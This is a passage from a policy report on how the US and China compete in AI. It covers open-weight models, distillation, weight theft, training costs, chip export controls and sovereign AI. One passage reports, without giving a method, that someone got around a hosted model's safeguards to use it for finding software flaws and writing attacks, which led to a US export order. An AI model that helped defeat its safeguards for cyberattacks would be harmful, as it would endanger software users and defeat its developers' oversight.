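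Moonshot advises using 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips), according to the cloud company Hyperstack, but AMD's test shows that the model can run on fewer. It runs more efficiently when many chips with fast connections share the work, which matters to anyone serving many users. Smaller open models run on a laptop. For the large ones, a user without chips has to rent them, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count in which only 30 countries had public cloud data centres that offered suitable chips.

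Open weights mostly spread the capability of companies that trail the leaders, since the leading American companies keep their best models closed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* acknowledges that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. A ministry in Jakarta that downloads Kimi K3 catches up with Moonshot, which is still some months behind Anthropic and OpenAI and has to close that gap in other ways.

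### Published methods and moving staff

For years, rivals could learn the leading AI companies' methods by reading their papers. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind almost every language model since. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but gave almost no such details for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use this example to show how secretive the leading companies have become. They think improvements in training now spread mainly when employees change companies, though rivals sometimes discover the same improvement themselves.

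Chinese developers publish more than American ones. For example, anyone can read that Kimi K3 handles long documents by keeping a fixed-size summary in 69 of its 93 layers, instead of a record that grows with every word. American companies, which are ahead, can use such ideas without publishing anything in return, so at present they learn more from Chinese papers than Chinese developers learn from theirs.

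Leaders have less control over their staff. Schneider and Mittelsteadt wrote around 2023, in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, that Chinese companies could offer top researchers salaries in the millions, or employ them at laboratories in the San Francisco Bay Area. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, started in AI at one of those laboratories. Researchers who move take their tacit knowledge with them, but a new employer that is short of chips may not be able to use much of it.

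### Distillation

In distillation, a developer asks a strong "teacher" model questions, keeps the useful answers and trains a weaker "student" model to give similar ones. This saves the developer the harder work of producing good answers from scratch. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 academic example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and ended up with 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

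The student model acquires only some of the teacher's skills, and it has to be decent to begin with. It also can't learn from a teacher that isn't available yet, so a company that relied on distillation alone would always be behind. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American models (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they say these companies broke the American companies' terms of use to extract billions of tokens, or pieces of text, probably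 with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call this "the core—not merely a supplement" of how the companies develop AI.

The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model, because it leaves out the cost of the data acquired in this way. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, writes that the figure had convinced markets that a frontier model could be cheap. If the agencies are right, American companies bore part of the cost of DeepSeek's model by training the models it learned from.

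Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They list American models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and its successor, R1. The list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. DeepSeek released V3 at the end of 2024 and R1 early in 2025, so GPT-5 can't have helped train the original version of either. The agencies may have meant later versions.

Before the accusation became public, US officials raised the matter at a meeting in Chengdu in July, and Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique. According to an unnamed US official, the Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

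The more important disagreement is about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress. The same US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Blocking distillation would make the lag much longer if Washington is right, but only slightly longer if the other two are. None of the three estimated how much of the progress came from distillation.

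Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, did about as well in AISI's tests as Claude Mythos 5, which only some trusted American organisations could use in early July. Moonshot probably couldn't query Mythos 5 freely, so the comparison is a rough test of how much the company relies on imitation. It may still have learned a good deal from Claude Fable 5, a related model for the general public, which the US agencies say Moonshot used in training Kimi K3. The result makes it hard to believe that Moonshot can only imitate, but it doesn't show how far behind the company would be without learning from American models.

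The agencies want American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The US government had already promised action in the spring, but Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that its plan would worry the Chinese laboratories. A company that sells answers to millions of customers can't be sure what each customer does with them. It could sell to fewer people, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but it can't do that for long if it wants the world to depend on its models.

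### Theft of weights

A thief who copies a hosted model's weights gets all of its skills at once, possibly before the owner has released the model. The thief can also use its outputs to train other models, and nobody can block that access. But a stolen model needs the same chips as an open-weight model, and it goes out of date, so the thief has to break in again or learn to train a successor.

Leaders can make theft harder, though perhaps not hard enough to stop a determined government. Schneider and Mittelsteadt quote Amodei as saying that if a state made stealing Anthropic's weights its top priority, "they would succeed." He said this about three years ago, and companies have had time to improve their security since.

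Theft of an AI model would probably hurt the leader's sales less than its military or research lead. A government can use a stolen model in secret, but a company that sold one openly to foreign banks would risk exposure and lawsuits.

### The falling cost of a given capability

Even a rival with no access to the leader's models or staff would get there eventually, because the cost of training a model of a given quality keeps falling. Pilz and colleagues describe this in two steps. Money buys computation, and computation buys performance:

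performance = *f*<sub>a</sub>( *f*<sub>h</sub>(investment) )

Here *f*<sub>h</sub> is how much computation a dollar buys, which improves as chips get better. *f*<sub>a</sub> is how much performance that computation produces, which improves as researchers find better training methods. An increase in either raises the performance a given budget buys.

One result, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, is that more and more developers can afford a given level of capability. The other, the performance effect, is that a developer with a given budget can reach a higher level than before. The leader also benefits from the performance effect, so it can keep advancing while others catch up to its earlier levels.

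Suppose the same money goes three times as far each year. That is an assumption, but it fits the examples in the paper. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which works out at nearly fourfold a year. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of what it had cost two years earlier, or slightly more than threefold a year. A capability that costs $100 million today would then become cheaper as follows:

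| Years from now | Cost of today's $100 million capability | What a $100 million budget buys, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $300 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $900 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $2,700 million |

A follower with $10 million to spend can match today's $100 million model in about two years and one month. By then, a leader still spending $100 million has a model that would cost about $1 billion to build today. If neither budget changes, the follower stays about two years and one month behind, even as older capabilities get cheaper.

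Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest investors were doubling their spending on training compute every two years. If only the leader does this, the follower needs about three years to match what the leader achieves in year three.

Falling costs probably don't fully explain why China is so close. At a threefold yearly gain, a follower with equally good methods would have to spend about 58 percent as much as the leader to stay within six months. Gomes cites 2025 estimates that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China about 15 percent. A five-to-one difference in spending would mean a lag of about 18 months. National totals don't show what went into any one model, and Chinese companies have also used chips in other countries. Still, the measured lag is only four to eight months, so Chinese companies are probably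 getting a lot from distillation, published research or their own ingenuity.

The leader may also gain more than threefold a year if it keeps its best methods secret or designs its own chips, as Google does. But its advantage fades on tasks where little improvement is left, such as reading handwritten digits, which computers have done with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s.

The cost of running a finished model has fallen even faster. For a model as good as GPT-3.5, it fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to a Stanford report that Gomes cites. This helps users everywhere, but Gomes objects that a country that can run somebody else's model cheaply still cannot train its own. It may also depend on a foreign company to host the model.

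### Do open weights make containment impossible?

Gomes thinks no single country's restrictions are likely to contain open models, because people can easily copy them across borders. That is certainly true of the models already published. Whether it will be true of future models depends on the few companies that can afford to train a model near the frontier and give it away. The best open models come from a handful of Chinese companies, all of which have to obey the same government.

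Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai also keep some models closed, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of 8 July carried by The Straits Times. Reuters reported that the Chinese Ministry of Commerce had met all three companies over the previous month to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. Officials also discussed making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offence under the national security law. The limits might apply only to future models, and Reuters' sources didn't know whether they would ever take effect.

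Chinese legal experts had proposed more definite rules in May, in a discussion that a journal of the Supreme People's Court summarised. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The most sensitive frontier models would stay unpublished or be available only within China.

On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its list of banned or restricted exports. The proposed bans include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that work for the military or central parts of government, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times.

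The exemptions matter more for open weights. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access to models through websites, apps or other online services. They would also exempt anything already public through open releases or academic papers, since the ministry could not recall those files. Exports of open-source technology would get simplified licences. Public comments closed on 15 November and final rules will follow, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft came out.

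If the final rules keep this distinction, a Chinese company will be able to sell a model's answers abroad without a licence but may need one to publish its weights. That would give it a reason to host its best models instead, and the government could later order it to cut off foreign customers. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is letting the supply of open models continue for now while making clear that it can stop it.

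Webster (2026) had reached a similar view in August in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* Xi Jinping had told a conference in July that the world should "encourage open source and openness", which some listeners took as a promise. Webster notes that Xi turned next to security and control. He believes the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. It did not stop the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, though it could have, so it evidently found the risks acceptable.

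He also explains that open models benefit China by putting its technology into products around the world, helping start-ups attract investors and staff, and undercutting American companies' prices. They help China cope with its shortage of chips too. A Chinese company may not have enough chips both to serve the whole world and to train its next model, but people who download its weights run the model on their own chips.

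Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this, since the government already watches its internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese targets are a more plausible reason to stop. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) that as open models approach the abilities of Mythos, China may decide, as the United States did, that they are too dangerous to release.

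Webster made this prediction when the best Chinese models were well behind the American ones in cyber skills. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, and Moonshot still published its weights in November. Beijing either judged that risk acceptable too or had not yet set up a way to stop the release.

Companies outside China also release open models. The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) reports that the French company did so in October. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which it presents as an American alternative to Chinese models. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other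 coding tests. If China stopped publishing, people could still get new open models, but probably worse ones.

A Chinese ban on open releases would not lengthen the American lead over China, because Moonshot and DeepSeek would keep the knowledge they have now. It would mostly affect companies and governments in other countries. They could keep the Chinese models they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind the frontier every month. To get newer models close to the frontier, they would have to become customers of an American or Chinese company that could cut them off.

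## What a leader can still withhold: chips, rented computing and hosted models

However a rival acquires an AI model, it needs chips to run the model and many more to train a successor. A leader can refuse to sell those chips, stop rivals from renting them in other countries, or keep its best models on its own machines and decide who may use them. The United States has tried all three. Its chip controls have kept Chinese companies short of compute since 2022, although many chips have got through. Its attempt to keep two Anthropic models from foreigners lasted less than three weeks and alarmed its allies.

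### Why AI chips are a chokepoint

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models. Outside China, AMD, Google and a few others design nearly all the rest. These companies rely on TSMC of Taiwan to make their most advanced chips, and TSMC relies on ASML for extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which nobody else sells. The fast memory that these chips need comes mainly from three companies, two of them South Korean. A country that can't buy the finished chips would have to replace several of these companies at once.

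The United States can't control this chain alone. It has the leading designers, and its export law reaches some foreign products made with American technology, but the factories and the lithography machines belong to companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) suggest that countries with such assets could use them to bargain for reliable access to AI. They also mention China's dominance in raw materials such as lithium. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) gives fear of Chinese retaliation as one reason Washington may never fully commit to tight controls.

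Training and running a model make different demands on chips. In training, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections and usually sit in the same place. A developer with half as many chips has to train for twice as long or settle for less training. Running a model is easier to divide up because each user's question is a separate job. Separate groups of chips can handle these jobs, perhaps in different countries, and older chips will often do if there are enough of them. A developer short of chips has to choose between training a better model and serving more customers.

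A developer can use chips in another country. A Beijing company, for example, can train a model in a Malaysian data centre and bring home only the weights.

Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual scale of frontier training in 2026, at $3 billion to $5 billion. Such a cluster needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. According to an index they cite from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the United States and China together control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. Rhodium estimates the American share at about six times all the computing power available to Chinese companies, unless US policy changes.

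Chinese chip output is harder to estimate. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That would fill two clusters of the size Woodward and Rogoyski describe, though with weaker chips than Nvidia's. Huawei depends on Chinese factories that have no extreme-ultraviolet machines. Their older machines must expose the finest layers several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party blames this weaker equipment for China's weaker chips, its dependence on foreign data centres and its lagging models.

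### How much of the lead comes from compute

A shortage of chips matters less if better methods can make up for it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much better methods can compensate. They collected the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They calculated each model's training compute from its number of weights and the amount of text it was trained on.

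They then divided the differences between models into four parts. The first is compute. The second is progress that everyone shares, such as published methods. The third is a company's own skill, or "secret sauce", which shows up when its models regularly do better than their compute and release date would predict. The fourth is whatever is peculiar to one model. Their equation is

ln( *y* / (1 − *y*) ) = constant + 0.79 log<sub>10</sub>*C* + period + company + model

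Here *y* is the score corrected for lucky guesses, so *y*/(1 − *y*) is the odds of a right answer, and *C* is training compute. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the left-hand side, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. A model that scored 50 percent would then score about 69 percent.

The equation can also be used to express skill as an equivalent amount of compute. Shared progress between the first and last parts of the period added 0.69, and matching that gain with compute alone would have taken 10<sup>0.69/0.79</sup>, or about 7.5, times as much. By the same method, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Among models from the same company, after adjusting for release dates, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th.

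These factors are very large, but they look less so when compared with the growth in compute. The table explains two changes in the odds. The best model improved, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15 percent shrank, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| | Best model | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
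|---|---|---|
| Score | rose from 30.2% to 84.6% | rose from 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | about 5,000 times as much | about one-fiftieth as much |
| Contribution of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Contribution of shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Contribution of company skill | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Contribution of the individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change in log-odds (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

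Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to compute. Compute accounts for more than 100 percent of the improvement at the frontier, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models. Below the frontier, shared progress and company skill together made up for a fiftyfold cut in compute. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute than its rivals.

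The finding for the frontier is less certain than the percentages suggest. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the figure is an outside estimate, though compute still dominates when the study leaves such estimates out. The study also excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and now lead the field. Including the ten that existed at the time reduced the estimated role of compute in frontier progress, though it remained the largest factor. The secrets that matter most are also the hardest to measure. The study estimates that OpenAI's skill gives it an advantage over a small developer equivalent to having about ten times the compute, but the estimate is so uncertain that there may be no advantage at all.

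The study counts distillation as part of a company's own skill, but Microsoft's efficient small models, for example, learned partly from text generated by larger OpenAI models. Some of what looks like a follower's ingenuity may therefore depend on the leader's compute.

Even so, the study helps explain how Chinese companies can be only four to eight months behind with about a sixth of the compute. A follower aims for a level the leader has already reached, and efficiency matters more there than at the frontier. The explanation is only partial, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is far closer to the frontier than a small model that scores 18 percent. On the second of the five questions, whether production depends on a chokepoint, the answer is yes for a country that wants to take the lead, but a country content to follow can get by with far fewer chips.

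### The chip controls and the gaps in them

Each round of US controls since 2022 has followed the discovery of a way around the previous one, except in January 2026, when the US substantially loosened the controls.

| Date | What the government did | The gap or problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China advanced chips and the equipment for making them | China could buy the best chips openly |
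| October 2023 | Redefined advanced chips, and added more countries and Chinese-owned firms abroad | Slightly altered chips, and purchases through third countries |
| January 2026 | Allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips | Lost sales, and China's push to do without American chips |
| May 2026 | Confirmed that the rule on Chinese-owned firms abroad still applied | Exporters' doubts about which rules were in force |
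| November 2026 | Required licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | Chinese companies rented chips they could not buy |

The 2022 rules defined an advanced chip partly by how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and were legal to sell to China. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. The rules of October 2023 stopped these sales by restricting chips based on processing power instead. They also put 13 Chinese chip design entities on the trade blacklist, so that foreign factories needed a licence to make chips for them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

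The same rules required a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was based. Some exporters later doubted whether this requirement still applied, because in May 2025 the government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licensing plan from the last days of the Biden administration. But the requirement was older than the framework and had stayed in force throughout, according to an article on Mondaq.

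President Trump announced the sale of H200s to China in December 2025. The US government was using the chokepoint to raise money instead of withholding the chips. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (The Computer & Internet Lawyer, 2026) interprets the new rules as requiring the chips to go first to the United States for laboratory tests and incur a 25 percent tariff on arrival. The official text in the Federal Register caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume American customers receive. Exporters also have to show that Chinese orders won't take factory capacity away from American ones.

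Renting was the largest remaining gap in the export controls. A Chinese company could not buy a restricted chip, but it could rent one from a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called this a path of least resistance for companies under restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China.

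Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H200s. A cluster of 100,000 would have about 130 times the limit. The limit also affects companies that only want to run a model, since 760 chips would hold about a dozen copies of Kimi K3 at the 64 chips per copy that Moonshot recommends. Data centres can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among linked sites. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media use.

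Sellers now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

### Do the chip controls work?

The clearest sign that renting mattered comes from Moonshot. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say the company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to foreign data centres. Even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before, Moonshot's average lag would rise by about three months, because its latest model would be six months old on average with releases a year apart, compared with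 three months old with releases six months apart. This is a forecast, and the rule had been in force for barely two weeks by early December.

Evidence about the earlier controls is harder to interpret. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2025) argues that good controls delay Chinese developers, raise their costs and give the United States time to spread its own AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls have limited Chinese companies' compute, but points out that DeepSeek released competitive models anyway. It argues that developers increasingly improve AI through better algorithms rather than more computing power. The study by Mertens and colleagues supports this for models below the frontier but not for frontier models. DeepSeek's success also doesn't show what the company would have achieved with five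 times as many chips.

The controls have leaked in several ways. The House committee found that China lawfully buys large numbers of advanced chips, gets around the rules through foreign data centres, and is still the largest market for chipmaking equipment. American and allied companies also still service some restricted machines they have sold. In the best-known recent case, US officials investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers with American compute. Rhodium summarises press reports that the Commerce Department paused the investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the export control bureau. The department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November. The Institute for Security and Technology says the conditions on H200 sales are hard to audit once the chips have been exported.

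Rhodium has estimated how different policies would affect the American advantage in compute. In its first scenario, Chinese companies are allowed to rent compute from the big American cloud companies. In the second, the United States withdraws the H200 licences and strictly enforces its rules on renting and smuggling. The table gives US compute as a multiple of all the compute available to Chinese companies.

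| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking disappoints | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised renting | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese chipmaking disappoints whatever the United States does, strict controls raise the 2030 multiple from 5 to 17. If compute becomes three times as productive each year, as assumed earlier for falling costs, that would put a follower with equally good methods about 13 months further behind. But strict controls might themselves make Chinese chipmaking succeed, because Chinese buyers would have no alternative and Beijing would pay for new factories. If chipmaking would have disappointed under the loose policy but succeeds under the strict one, the 2030 multiple is 5 under either policy. Strict controls would then have given the United States a bigger advantage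 around 2027, but it would have permanently lost its Chinese customers.

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November, used to make roughly this argument. Anthropic disagrees and wants no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Each position suits the company's business, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Rhodium's description of Chinese policy makes Huang's version less convincing. Beijing is already discouraging the use of American chips in order to promote its own, so more American sales might not slow Chinese chipmaking very much. But China can hardly be sure of supplies that Washington has cut off before, and every new restriction strengthens the case for its own chip factories.

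Controls on chipmaking equipment probably matter more in the long run than controls on chips. A smuggled chip helps one developer for a few years, whereas a lithography machine can make chips for decades.

### The models that were withdrawn in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the reported reason was that somebody had found a way around the safeguards and could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write attacks. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

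The order was an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that a particular export needs a licence. The department can send such a letter without first publishing a rule or asking for comments. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council and the State Department, discussed the "unprecedented" controls three days later in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

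They were unusual because they treated the use of a hosted model as an export, even though the weights stay where they are. The US government had not generally treated foreigners' use of American online software as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns that the same theory could cover a wide range of online services with foreign users. It also reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers.

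Congress was already considering a bill to clarify that export law covers some kinds of remote access, which suggests that existing law was at least unclear. The November rule on data centres avoids much of this difficulty because it requires a licence to supply the chips. It may therefore be easier to defend in court than the June order, although Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's claims about past arrangements contestable.

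Access returned in stages. On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners to use Mythos, but otherwise only approved American institutions could use it. Customers abroad got Fable back on 1 July, after Anthropic agreed to stronger safeguards.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the order was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That was true for many customers, but less true of cyber skills, the reported reason for the order, because the best open models were then about four to seven months behind. The restriction on foreigners lasted only 19 days, but the order may have worked quite well as a way of making a company fix a safety problem. Fable came back with tighter safeguards, so the government could say it got what it wanted.

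Foreign customers had no warning and usually no right to compensation. Those who used the models through large cloud companies lost access too, because the order applied to Anthropic as the supplier. Some businesses had built the models into their daily operations, and their work stopped partway through. French President Macron said European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. An article in Lawfare called it a fallacy to think the United States could capture most of the gains from AI by reserving its best models for itself.

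The government has kept the power to intervene. Other leading developers have reportedly accepted its right to approve customers for their most advanced models, and a June executive order created a process for reviewing new models before release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration still hadn't published its framework for licensing models. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

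### What other countries can do about it

Many governments have responded to this kind of dependence with "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can run, and ideally build, under its own control. Woodward and Rogoyski think that few countries can build it at the frontier. The cost of the hardware and energy for the largest training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a country would have to keep raising its spending just to keep up. Falling costs would let it build last year's model, but not the current one. They compare several national programmes:

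| Country or region | What it is building | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Its own open models and a five-gigawatt data centre campus | American chips, with conditions on exports and on working with China |
| Saudi Arabia | 2,200 megawatts of data centres, at a planned cost of over $100 billion | American technology and its rules |
| European Union | Four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips and expensive electricity |
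| India | Models for Indian languages, and a supercomputer that the Emirates are paying for | Foreign capital and chips |
| United Kingdom | Public computing, safety testing and a national open model | Access to American frontier models |

Sovereign AI projects are often small compared with those of the leading countries. Isambard-AI, the main British supercomputer for AI, draws about 5 megawatts, a small fraction of what one frontier training cluster needs. The index from the Center for a New American Security found that about 70 percent of sovereign AI projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Countries that build their own data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies usually still use American chips.

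Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a cheaper plan, in which a government runs open models on machines at home for its most important work. This costs from tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, and adapting a model to the country's own languages costs less than $10 million. They advise organisations to have at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, plus an open model whose weights they store themselves, and to practise switching between them. In a June memorandum, the US president similarly told national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers.

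One short shutdown can change customers' behaviour for years. In an invented example, a bank in Frankfurt thinks there is a 5 percent chance each year of another three-week shutdown, which would cost it $20 million, so its expected loss is $1 million a year. Keeping an open model ready would cost $500,000 a year but cut the damage from a shutdown to $4 million and the expected loss to $200,000 a year, saving the bank $300,000 a year overall. If the bank does this, it may still use the American model every day, but it will have paid most of the cost of leaving, so a cheaper or better rival could win it over much more easily.

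Something similar happened with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski expect AI to go the same way, since even allies never fully trust assurances of access. Countries have similar motives for replacing a foreign AI model, but far fewer can afford to, because a frontier model is out of date within months while a satellite system stays useful for many years. GPS remained popular after its rivals appeared, but the United States lost the power to leave other countries without satellite navigation.

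The open models that countries would fall back on also carry political risks. China may stop publishing its best ones, and in July 2026 the US government was reportedly considering limits on the use of Chinese open models. A group of companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta published a defence of open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week, though Anthropic has written that banning American businesses from using such models would do nothing to stop criminals from misusing them. A country that has already stored the weights and has the chips to run them can keep using the models even if either government changes its policy.

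### Where denial works

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. The record since 2022 suggests that advanced chips and the machines that make them are such a chokepoint, and that hosted models mostly are not. A Chinese developer that can't get Nvidia's best chips has to use fewer or worse ones, whereas a foreign company that can't get Fable can use another American model or a Chinese one a few months behind.

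The fifth question was whether the leader can deny access without driving users to rivals. With hosted models, this works only on the few customers who need the very best and can't get it elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski rightly object that even a control that eventually fails can do harm, since a country might spend months without the best defences against cyberattacks. But this harm would fall on allies as much as on anyone, because American companies sell few frontier models to China. The leader can deny access to chips for longer, though doing so gives up sales and encourages China to make its own. An August 2026 article in Just Security similarly concludes that controls on chipmaking equipment still cause damaging delays but can't decide who leads in AI.

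A government can have a hosted model switched off within hours, but customers can often replace it within weeks. A chip embargo takes a year or more to hurt because the chips a country already owns keep working, but once it does, there is no quick replacement. A ministry that drops an American model after June 2026 and runs a Chinese open one in its own data centre will probably still buy American chips to run it. The United States could not then shut down the ministry's AI overnight, but it could still make the system hard to expand or modernise.

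## Whether AI standards and products tie users to a supplier

The first of the five questions, whether users need a common design and find it hard to leave, has a different answer for each layer of AI technology. A company can often replace its AI model by changing only a few lines of code and testing the result. Replacing its AI chips may require rewriting software that took years to tune, and replacing the business software around the model may require retraining its whole staff.

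| Layer | What a user has to change in order to leave | How costly that is |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and their programming software | The chips, and the code written and tuned for them | High for developers who train models, lower for those who only run them |
| Cloud services | Databases, security settings and staff skills | High for large organisations |
| Models | An internet address, a model's name and some instructions | Low, unless somebody has to approve the new model |
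| Protocols that connect models to tools | Very little, since the main ones are open to everyone | Very low |
| Applications | Records, automated processes and employees' habits | Often high |

American companies are strong in all three expensive layers. But most of that lock-in benefits companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, and does little for the developers of the best models.

### Chips and CUDA

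Programmers control Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a software platform that the company released in 2007 and that works only on its chips. An AI chip has thousands of small processing units that work at the same time, and a short program called a kernel divides an operation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, among them. CUDA includes a language for writing kernels, tools that translate them into the chip's own instructions, and libraries of kernels that Nvidia's engineers have already made fast.

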